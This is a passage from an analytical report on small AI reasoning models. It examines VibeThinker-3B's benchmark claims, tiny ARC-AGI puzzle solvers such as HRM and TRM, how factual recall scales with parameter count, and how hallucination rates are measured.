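The method then groups attempts that reached the same answer, adds up their reliabilities, and picks the answer with the highest total. An answer reached by three attempts with no rejected claims (total 3.0) would narrowly beat one reached by nine attempts that each had one rejected claim (total 2.95).

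This method raises the AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1%, HMMT from 89.3% to 95.4%, IMO-AnswerBench from 76.4% to 80.6% and GPQA-Diamond from 70.2% to 72.9%. It removes more than half of the errors on HMMT but only about a tenth on GPQA-Diamond, which is roughly what one would expect if the model cannot check facts it hasn't learned. However, it also removes less than a fifth of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, where facts are presumably not the main difficulty.

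The gain requires much more computation, because the model writes 32 full solutions instead of one and then judges 160 claims. If its solutions were as long as a large model's, the 32 attempts alone would take about as much computation as one attempt by a model with 96 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. Checking short claims should take much less computation than rereading whole solutions, as the team says, but the report gives no token counts for either.

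It also gives no score for a plain majority vote over the same 32 attempts, a serious omission. Voting alone raised the score of DeepSeek's early reinforcement-trained model by almost 16 points on AIME 2024, and claim-checking may improve on voting or add almost nothing to it. The rivals' scores use neither method, so only the ordinary pass@1 figures should be compared with them.

### How much the scores can bear

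Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of VibeThinker-3B's results by early October 2026, even though the weights are public. The available commentary discusses the team's own figures. Raschka notes that the competing models' scores come from their developers' reports, leaderboards and other published records, with no shared test procedure.

LiveCodeBench v6 has two definitions, and the difference matters most where the gaps between models are small. According to *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, one set contains 131 problems and the other 454, and the larger set generally gives higher scores. The team tested the 1.5B model on the smaller set and warned that some competing models might have been tested on the larger one. The 3B report does not specify which set it used, so the 3B model's near tie with DeepSeek V3.2 could hide a real lead for either model.

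The AIME has a different weakness. It has only thirty questions, so each is worth more than three points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the evidence on small models' reasoning scores and finds them fragile. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as fifteen points.

Xu and colleagues average 64 attempts at each AIME question to reduce the randomness between runs, but this doesn't make up for the small number of questions. If we treat the thirty questions as a sample of possible AIME questions, the standard error on a score of 94.3% could be as high as four percentage points. The nine larger top-tier models with AIME 2026 scores in the report all score between 89.8% and 95.8%, a difference of less than two questions. The results show that VibeThinker-3B belongs in that group, but they are too imprecise to rank the models within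 it.

The model may also have seen the questions before. Robert and Qader report that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory but do badly on tests released after their training. They also report that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, the family on which both VibeThinker models are based. Random rewards do not help Llama or OLMo models, so the improvement must come from something already in Qwen's pre-training.

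In 2025, Xu and colleagues answered the contamination charge by noting that Alibaba released the 1.5B model's base in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME and HMMT took place, so the base could not have memorised them. This is a good argument for the base, but it doesn't cover the later training data, which the team checked by searching for runs of ten matching words. Such a search catches copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Random rewards are unlikely to account for a rise from 4.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2025, but neither report tests whether the recipe would work as well on a base from another family.

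The LeetCode contests are the best evidence against contamination because they finished only two weeks before the report's date. The Decoder writes that they took place after training had ended, which would rule out contamination for those problems. But the report gives no date for the end of training and calls the contests only "recent" and "unseen".

Large models also contributed directly to the result. The report does not name its teacher models, but a user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked why VibeThinker-3B called itself DeepSeek. Someone replying for the team on the WeiboAI page said that some of the mathematics data came from open datasets of mixed origin, and that nobody had trained the model specifically to know its own identity. Some of the solutions in that data were therefore probably DeepSeek's. The scores show that a 3B model can have these skills, but not that it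 could have learned them without larger models.

### Does reasoning compress?

The team generalises from its results to what it calls the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. It argues that solving problems with checkable answers relies on a limited set of procedures: searching for an approach, keeping track of conditions, catching mistakes and combining steps. Because the same procedures apply to many problems, a small number of parameters can hold them. One fact, however, rarely helps with another, so a model has to store each separately, and each parameter can store only a limited number of bits. On this view, a small model can match a large one in reasoning but not in factual knowledge.

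Training with help from teacher models does not count against the hypothesis, because how a model acquired a skill does not affect whether 3 billion parameters can hold it. Far smaller models built for a single type of puzzle already show that some reasoning fits in very few parameters. The open questions are whether the kind of reasoning that frontier models do fits in 3 billion, and whether knowledge is what separates those models from VibeThinker-3B.

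Like the OJBench results discussed earlier, the GPQA-Diamond scores in the team's own tables don't fit the hypothesis neatly. Qwen3.5-4B beats VibeThinker-3B by six points with only a billion more parameters, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scores 81.9%, within a point of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. These results would be unexpected if the test measured knowledge and knowledge needed parameters. Most likely, GPQA-Diamond scores depend on reasoning and subject-specific training as well as recall. Post-training raised the 1.5B model's score from 16.4% to 46.7% without adding parameters.

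Comparing the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models doesn't separate the two abilities either. The GPQA-Diamond score rose by 23.5 points, which is between the gains on AIME 2025 (17 points) and HMMT (almost 39). The 3B model also had a different base model and a better training recipe, so some of each gain is not due to size.

The hypothesis would be easier to assess if someone trained models of several sizes in the same way and measured reasoning and recall separately. Researchers would also need to decide in advance which programming problems require knowledge. Otherwise, the hypothesis's defenders could attribute any failure on a verifiable task to a missing fact.

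### The same lessons at five sizes

A controlled study from September 2025 comes closer to this. *Scale or Reason?* (originally titled *When Does Reasoning Matter?*), by Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on answers from the same teacher. The teacher was Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning, and it answered each question both ways. One set of student models learned from the plain answers and another from the answers with reasoning, so the difference between them is due to the reasoning itself. The study used no reinforcement learning.

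The table shows average scores after training on about 1.3 million general-purpose examples. The open-ended mathematics tests include the AIME, and the general multiple-choice questions cover common sense, elementary science and miscellaneous knowledge.

| Student size | Open-ended mathematics, plain | Open-ended mathematics, reasoning | General multiple choice, plain | General multiple choice, reasoning |
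|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

Reasoning improved mathematics scores at every model size, enough for the 3B student to outscore a 14B student trained only on plain answers. On general multiple-choice questions, it lowered the smallest model's scores, made no difference at 1.5B and gave modest gains at larger sizes.

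This is partly evidence against the compression hypothesis. With the recipe held constant, the reasoning students' mathematics score rose by 19 points between 3B and 14B, while their score on general multiple choice rose by 15. (The general scores were closer to the teacher's 95.4, so they had less room to rise.) If mathematical reasoning fitted into 3 billion parameters and knowledge did not, mathematics should have levelled off first. However, the students made only a single pass through the data, and VibeThinker-3B had far more training. Small models may be able to reach the same level as larger ones but need much more training to do so. This claim is weaker than the team's, but it fits both sets of results better.

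Boizard and colleagues also trained students on 300,000 mathematics examples alone. The 3B reasoning student scored 57.5 on open-ended mathematics, slightly above its general-purpose counterpart's 55.4. On general open-ended tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions, it scored 48.6, while the general-purpose student scored 64.7. This gap was much wider at 0.5B and narrower at 14B. Students that learned plain answers to the same mathematics problems lost much less general ability, so Boizard and colleagues attribute the loss to the reasoning format rather than the subject.

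VibeThinker-3B seems to have avoided some of this damage. It scored 93.4% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, about the same as Kimi K2.5. Its training included ordinary conversation and a final stage on following instructions, in which programs rewarded the model for meeting much the same requirements that IFEval checks. The score is good evidence that the model follows format rules, but it doesn't measure how well the model gives other, more open-ended kinds of help.

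The reasoning answers in the study were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain ones, so both training and use took more computation. When the researchers compared students at equal computation rather than equal size, a larger model trained on plain answers was usually the better choice. On general multiple choice, a 7B plain student matched a 3B reasoning student with a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning became competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly from 7B upwards. The paper is slightly inconsistent on this point, stating in one passage that no reasoning student matched plain training at equal training compute and in another that reasoning wins on open-ended tasks above 7B. The researchers repeated the study with a different teacher and with Google's Gemma 3 models as students, and they report the same main findings, so the results are not specific to Qwen.

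Smaller models waste more of their reasoning. Wrong answers were about twice as long as right ones at 0.5B and about 1.5 times as long at 14B, and the smaller students often explored dead ends or restated the problem. Stopping them at a length limit saved computation, with no net gain in accuracy. VibeThinker-3B still has a mild form of this problem, despite the training phase that rewarded brevity. When another user complained that the model often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, the reply on the WeiboAI page suggested a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens for hard problems.

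Student models can get most of the benefit without all of that length. When Boizard and colleagues trained them on plain answers for the first three quarters of the data and on reasoning for the last quarter, the models kept most of the improvement in open-ended mathematics. Where plain and reasoning models perform equally well with the same computation, Boizard and colleagues suggest using a small reasoning model if memory is limited, or a larger plain one if the answer has to come quickly.

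## Very small models on ARC-AGI puzzles

VibeThinker-3B is narrow, but it still reads and writes ordinary language. Some researchers have built much narrower networks, with 7 to 150 million parameters, that only solve puzzles. Their main benchmark is ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill. A few of these models have outscored well-known language models on it, and some of their developers conclude that better architecture can replace scale.

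### The puzzles and the test sets

An ARC-AGI task consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. In one task, a grey column divides the input into two panels, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both panels. An answer is correct only if every cell is right, and the solver has two attempts, so the scores below are pass@2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an average online worker solves 77% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark.

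The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes one evaluation set so that developers can test their own models, and keeps another offline to verify developers' claims. It calls the second set semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to an outside company. The two sets are matched for difficulty on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025, but not on ARC-AGI-1, so public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1 aren't directly comparable.

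### Refining an answer in a loop

Sapient, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Its 27 million parameters are split between a slow network and a fast one, a design loosely inspired by the brain. The two networks update a shared internal state and produce a draft grid, which an outer loop can feed back in for another round. The paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), presents this as a "viable alternative" to written chains of reasoning.

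Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reduced the design to one two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It works with the puzzle x, the current answer y and a block of numbers z that serves as scratch memory. Each cycle has two parts:

- z ← net(x, y, z), six times
- y ← net(y, z), once

The model runs three cycles per improvement step and up to 16 steps, for a total of up to 336 passes through its two-layer network. This makes it as deep as a 672-layer network, with only two layers' worth of parameters. During training, the model's answer is scored after every step, so the network learns to improve answers that are still partly wrong.

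TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set. On a set of very hard sudokus, its best variant scored 87.4%, while DeepSeek's R1 scored zero. Doubling the number of layers, with fewer loops to compensate, lowered the sudoku score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such small training sets, but offers no theory of why recursion helps so much.

Both models depend on augmentation. Developers make about a thousand versions of each puzzle by swapping colours or by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids. At test time, each model answers many versions of the same puzzle, and a program reverses the changes in its answers and selects the most common ones.

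Neither model sees the example pairs while it solves a puzzle. Each receives only the new input and an identifier for the puzzle, which retrieves a list of numbers learned in training. The puzzle's rule must already be in the parameters, so developers train the models on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks. This is legitimate because the test answers stay out of training, but it means that neither model can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without further training.

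The identifiers also complicate the parameter counts. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) counted 623 million parameters in a later recursive solver prepared for ARC-AGI-2, of which 610 million were in the table of puzzle identifiers. TRM stores 512 numbers for each version of each puzzle, so with 960 tasks and a thousand versions of each, its table could hold nearly 500 million numbers. That is about seventy times the advertised 7 million parameters, which cover only the network and leave out most of what the system has learned. However, TRM uses only one row of the table at a time, and its total parameter count is still under a thousandth of R1's.

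### Which parts of HRM mattered

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by the ARC Prize foundation, reports a verified score of 32% for HRM on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, compared with the 41% its developers had claimed on the public set. ARC Prize considered the drop large but within normal variation, and noted that a model overfitted to the public tasks could have fallen to 10% or less.

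ARC Prize then ran ablations, which means changing one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. It found that:

- An ordinary transformer of the same size, in place of the slow and fast networks, came within about five points of HRM. With no refinement, the two were level.
- One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- Refinement mattered most in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it had only one pass at test time.
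- Training on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, without 560 related tasks, lowered the score from 41% to 31%.
- Using 300 versions of each puzzle was nearly as good as using 1,000, and 30 versions came within 4% of the best result.

The hierarchy that gave HRM its name therefore contributed little. TRM's results support this conclusion, since it has no hierarchy and scored slightly higher. Architecture still mattered, because the refinement loop is also a design choice and had a large effect, but the ablations show that HRM's developers credited the wrong part of the design.

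The training experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that HRM had learned to reason in general. HRM kept most of its score when it trained only on the puzzles it would be tested on. ARC Prize compares this to CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter system that learns each puzzle from scratch. On this view, HRM's training stores a small program for each puzzle in its parameters. There was probably still some transfer between the 400 evaluation tasks, because ARC Prize did not have time to train on each one separately.

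### An ordinary transformer with grid coordinates

The highest-scoring of these small models has no refinement loop. Cognizant, a technology company, trained a 75-million-parameter transformer that generates the output grid one cell at a time, as a language model generates words. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the model scored about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Combining eight separately trained models raised the scores to about 80% and 22%.

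A transformer normally receives its input as a single line of tokens, which puts a cell far from the one directly below it. Cognizant gave each cell coordinates for its row, its column and the grid it belongs to. Training the model to predict four tokens at a time instead of one raised the ARC-AGI-1 score from about 70% to 76%. At test time, the model solves several transformed versions of the puzzle. Simple programs then reject answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size, and the model ranks the rest by the probability it assigns them across the versions.

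Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $13, or three cents for each of the 400 tasks. A 17-minute version still scored about 44%. These are Cognizant's own figures, and the training data included the example pairs from the public evaluation tasks. Unlike HRM, the model is given an example pair when it solves a puzzle, so it could in principle attempt a new puzzle. It is unknown how well it would do without training on that puzzle's example pairs.

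### BDH-CQ and the price of a puzzle

Pathway, an AI company in California, did not train its model on the evaluation tasks. The 150-million-parameter BDH-CQ reads the example pairs one after another and updates an internal memory with each, while its parameters stay fixed. It then refines its answer over repeated passes, without writing out any reasoning. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that it solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, or 29.5%. This is lower than TRM's or Cognizant's score, but BDH-CQ faced a harder version of the problem because it had not been trained on these puzzles.

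The company's main claim is that its model is cheaper to run. Each task took about 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low effort setting, scored 34.2% at $0.008 a task, about eleven times the cost.

There are several reasons to doubt that ratio. Pathway's figure covers only chip time, while OpenAI's is a retail price. Luna had cost $0.040 a task until OpenAI cut its prices by 80% on July 30, so the ratio fell from 57 to 11 without any change in either model's efficiency. Engdahl and colleagues also report a cost of $0.00265 a task for a run with the same score of 118, which would make Luna only three times as expensive. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so the two scores probably come from different puzzles.

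The checks on the result are not fully independent. The auditors, from Bielik AI and New York University, are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's weights. Pathway (2026) also cites a replication by Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, but lists him among its investors and advisers.

Kaiser said the result shows that "model architecture, not just scale" can drive the next leap in AI reasoning. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, went further: "The bottleneck was never intelligence. It was design." To support that claim, Pathway would need to train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same data and show that it does worse. Engdahl and colleagues report no such comparison, and they keep the model's dimensions and exact update rules secret. Cognizant's result also casts doubt on the claim, since the architecture of its model is largely conventional.

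The paper gives more detail on where BDH-CQ fails. The model sorted up to five coloured bars by length almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 outputs right. Including an example with eight bars raised that to 13. The model rotated and moved a small pattern correctly every time, but it always failed when it had to swap two of the pattern's colours and move it.

It is also inconsistent within a single task. On ConceptARC, a related set with three test inputs per task, it solved 78% of the inputs but solved all three in only 59% of tasks. In about a third of tasks, it solved only one or two, although the same rule applies to all three.

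### Frontier scores on the same puzzles

General models have improved very quickly on these puzzles. The table combines developers' figures with entries from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 20, 2026. The costs shown are for ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Source of scores | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 32% | 2% | ARC Prize, semi-private set | $1.48 |
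| TRM | 7M | 44.6% | 7.8% | Developer, public set | $1.76 |
| BDH-CQ | 150M | 29.5% | – | Developer, public set | $0.0007–0.0027 |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75M | about 76% | about 17% | Developer, public set | about $0.03 (estimate) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | ARC Prize | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Undisclosed | 97.5% | 90.4% | ARC Prize | about $0.5–0.6 |
| GPT-6.2 | Undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% | ARC Prize | – |

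(The parameter counts for HRM and TRM leave out the tables of puzzle identifiers.)

HRM and TRM cost more per task than Claude Opus 5, which solves almost all the puzzles. Their costs include training, which they need again for every new set of puzzles. A frontier developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers. A tiny network can therefore be expensive to use, although Cognizant's low cost shows that this kind of training need not be.

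Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison of TRM with the language models of 2025 also needs a correction. TRM scored 44.6%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.0% and o3-mini's 34.5%, but its score is from the public set, while o3-mini's is from the semi-private set, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). HRM scored nine points lower on the semi-private set than on the public set, a larger gap than TRM's 7.6-point lead over Gemini.

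### The fall from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids, colours and examples as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules are harder and more often combined. Cognizant's model fell from about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 to 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and TRM fell from 44.6% to 7.8%. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, but the benchmark's creators generally treat scores below 5% as noise. Grid coordinates and augmentation suit both versions equally well, so if these techniques had given a small model a general ability to infer rules, it should have kept much of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

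Large models have shown a similar drop. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Frontier models have since almost closed the gap between the two benchmarks, but the tiny specialised models have not. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small by the usual standard but 360 times the size of Cognizant's model, is in between. Scale may not fully explain this difference, since frontier developers don't disclose how many similar puzzles they train on, and some of their progress could also come from specialised practice. Still, the evidence that architecture can substitute for scale is much weaker on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

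These models can only do the kinds of puzzle they were trained on. Cognizant's model has a vocabulary of 14 tokens (ten colours and four markers), so it can't take a question in words, recall a fact or write a program. A different kind of puzzle needs a newly trained network and sometimes a different design. For example, the TRM variant that scored 87.4% on sudoku scored zero on mazes.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces single grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves, which a network that only turns one grid into another cannot do. The Decoder reported that no frontier model reached 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% for a total of about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reached 99.9% for about $19,000 with a setup that preserved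 its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

Small models compete on ARC-AGI-3, but the leading ones are not pure grid solvers. The entry that won ARC Prize's contest milestone at the end of June used a small open language model that plays each game by writing and running Python code.

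## Factual knowledge by model size

Unlike the puzzles given to the grid-solving networks, many of the questions people ask a language model require facts about the world. Without a search tool, the model has to rely on its parametric knowledge, the facts it can recall from its parameters. The VibeThinker team's compression-coverage hypothesis implies that a small model will lack some of the knowledge it needs, however well its developers train it. Recall tests on open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters mostly support this. However, a model's size has much less effect on how often it states falsehoods.

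### How many facts fit in a model

A model can give the year a particular museum opened only if it has stored that year. Li estimates that this takes about 9 bits, since a founding year between 1500 and 2025 has roughly 500 possible values and log₂ 500 ≈ 9. Better training can't reduce the number of bits much further, because the year can't be worked out from other facts the model has stored.

Li takes the capacity of a transformer from two earlier studies. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used synthetic facts and arrived at about 2 bits per parameter, while Morris and colleagues put it at about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models. For a model the size of VibeThinker-3B and one with a trillion parameters, that gives:

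- 3 billion parameters: 6 to 10.8 billion bits, or about 0.75 to 1.35 gigabytes
- 1 trillion parameters: 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or about 250 to 450 gigabytes

Both ranges are upper limits, and real models probably stay well below them. At 9 bits each, 6 billion bits would hold more than 600 million founding years, but the model also has to store the matching names and use some of the same parameters for grammar and reasoning. Repetition also affects how much a model memorises. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

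### Recall across 93 open models

Li's benchmark, which first appeared in April 2026, measures how much of this capacity models fill with facts. It has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401, nearly all for the easier tiers, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Most of the others come from Wikidata (557) and from the publication records of computer scientists (345). A typical Wikidata question asks when an institution was founded. The researcher questions ask for a person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Naming only the right subfield earns half a point.

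The tiers are based on six landmark models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong, assuming they were ambiguous.

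A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, and a false answer counts the same as a refusal, which is zero. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models:

score = 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points, and size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Li's published estimates imply a constant of about 24, so the fitted line predicts scores of roughly 32% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 72% for a trillion-parameter model. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters predict its recall better than its active parameters do. The slope is nearly the same for mixture-of-experts and dense models, at 14.5 and 15.1 points, so adding experts seems to add about as much knowledge as making a dense model larger, with much less arithmetic per token.

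Most of the gap between small and large models is in the middle tiers. A tenfold increase in size adds about 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the seventh. Nearly every model correctly answers questions about the most common facts, and even the best models correctly answer only about a quarter of the most obscure questions.

A fact can be obscure even when its subject is famous. For the most prominent Wikidata entities in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, though there were just 39 such questions. Li's explanation is that a well-known bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them include its opening date. Models are also prone to guess years, since any plausible four-digit number looks like an answer. Between 37% and 47% of the answers to year questions were false, compared with under 1%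 for capital cities.

Reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across the 30 models that Li tested with and without it. Li calls this a flat bonus, but the results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest loss, and Li attributes such losses largely to more frequent refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gain, with its accuracy in the sixth tier rising from 16.5% to 46.4%. Reasoning presumably helped it retrieve facts it had stored but couldn't produce immediately. Its overall gain was larger than the gain expected from a tenfold increase in size, so recall scores don't measure only how much a model has stored.

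### The Densing Law

Many other abilities need fewer parameters every year. Xiao and colleagues called this the Densing Law in 2024, after comparing 29 open base models. They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, so a 10-billion-parameter model that matches a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, according to the summary by Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*.

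Li tested whether recall also follows the Densing Law, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In this group, scores rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of model size, so under the law, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, a model of fixed size should have gained about 1.3 points a month. The actual gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

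This result rules out a rate close to the Densing Law's but allows slow improvement. At the top of the interval, a year of progress would improve recall as much as increasing the model's size by a factor of about 1.8, whereas the Densing Law implies a factor of almost eleven. Li's first version found a very slight decline over time, also indistinguishable from zero.

Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis on the first version, with controls for developer and model family, and the result held every time. They object to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover factual recall. Their objection seems right. Li's result limits the law's scope without contradicting it.

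By contrast, open models' scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size, and size explained only 52% of the variation. This is another reason to doubt that VibeThinker-3B's low GPQA score comes purely from missing facts. Scores on SimpleQA, which tests only recall, hardly changed, though Li had figures for only ten models.

In August 2026 Willison (2026) pointed out that Qwen3.8-27B was one point behind the much larger GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) on the Intelligence Index, a broader measure from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On Li's line, a size difference that large corresponds to about 23 points of recall.

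### What the estimates can't tell

The multi-trillion-parameter estimates for closed models that first drew attention to Li's paper are its weakest part. Li uses the fitted line to estimate a model's size from its score, and the first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found two serious problems. Scoring in the first version deducted points for false answers, and the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, though Sturb and LawrenceC do not trust that figure.

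Li, the sole author, replied under their post that his software agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that he had knowingly published too early. He agreed that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised version removes 89 faulty questions and no longer penalises false answers. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters (90% interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion). The line is fitted to only two sizes of open model above a trillion parameters, so even that interval is probably too narrow.

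The general relation between model size and factual recall is better supported, because the evidence comes from models whose sizes are public and the criticism did not overturn it.

Refusals are a further problem, because the revised scoring can't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that declines to state it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. The older model refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions and the newer one refused 85%. The newer model is unlikely to contain so much less knowledge. Taken at face value, the scores would also mean that Claude Opus shrank from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li therefore treats his figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

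How readily a model refuses to answer seems to depend far more on training than on size. In the three most obscure tiers, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini failed to give a correct answer, they gave a false one 98–99% of the time, although the two models presumably differ a good deal in size. For GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, small models from the next generation, the figure was 3–4%.

### Who knows more and who guesses more

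*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that scores knowledge and guessing separately. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

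The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures false answers as a share of the questions that a model failed to get right. For SimpleQA, OpenAI appears to measure them as a share of all questions, and this choice can reverse a ranking. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 answered 37.1% of all SimpleQA questions falsely and o3-mini 80.3%. Under the Artificial Analysis definition, the rates would be 99% for GPT-4.5 and 94% for o3-mini, because GPT-4.5 almost never declined to answer.

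Two models from the 2025 paper show how the measures are related. The first two rows give the published results, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 49% | 22% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 12% | 62% |
| Net score | −10 | −6 |

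GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line of models, but also more than twice as many false ones. Haiku has the better net score because it declined to answer more often. The answers it did give were about as accurate as GPT-5's. Excluding partly correct answers, 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. The hallucination rates alone could mislead someone into thinking Haiku's answers were three times as trustworthy.

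A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 in 2025. The test's instructions don't state the one-point penalty, although Kalai and colleagues would want them to. But the test does count towards a benchmark that developers compete on, Artificial Analysis' main index, where it is one of nine tests according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

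Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size among open models, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Size also did not predict the net score well. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, for example, had a better net score than some larger models. A model can raise its net score by declining to answer more often, so a result like this reflects its caution more than its knowledge.

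Net scores have risen since then, from a 2025 best of 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Across 86 models, scores were nearly the same on the published and secret questions, so there is no sign that developers gained much by training on the public set.

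The leading models differ in how often they answer correctly and how often they hallucinate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions falsely, which gives a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, and its net score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% falsely. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, since its net score is not among the top three. Because the sizes of these models are undisclosed, we can't tell from the current standings how much of the difference comes from size.

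### Mistaking the subject

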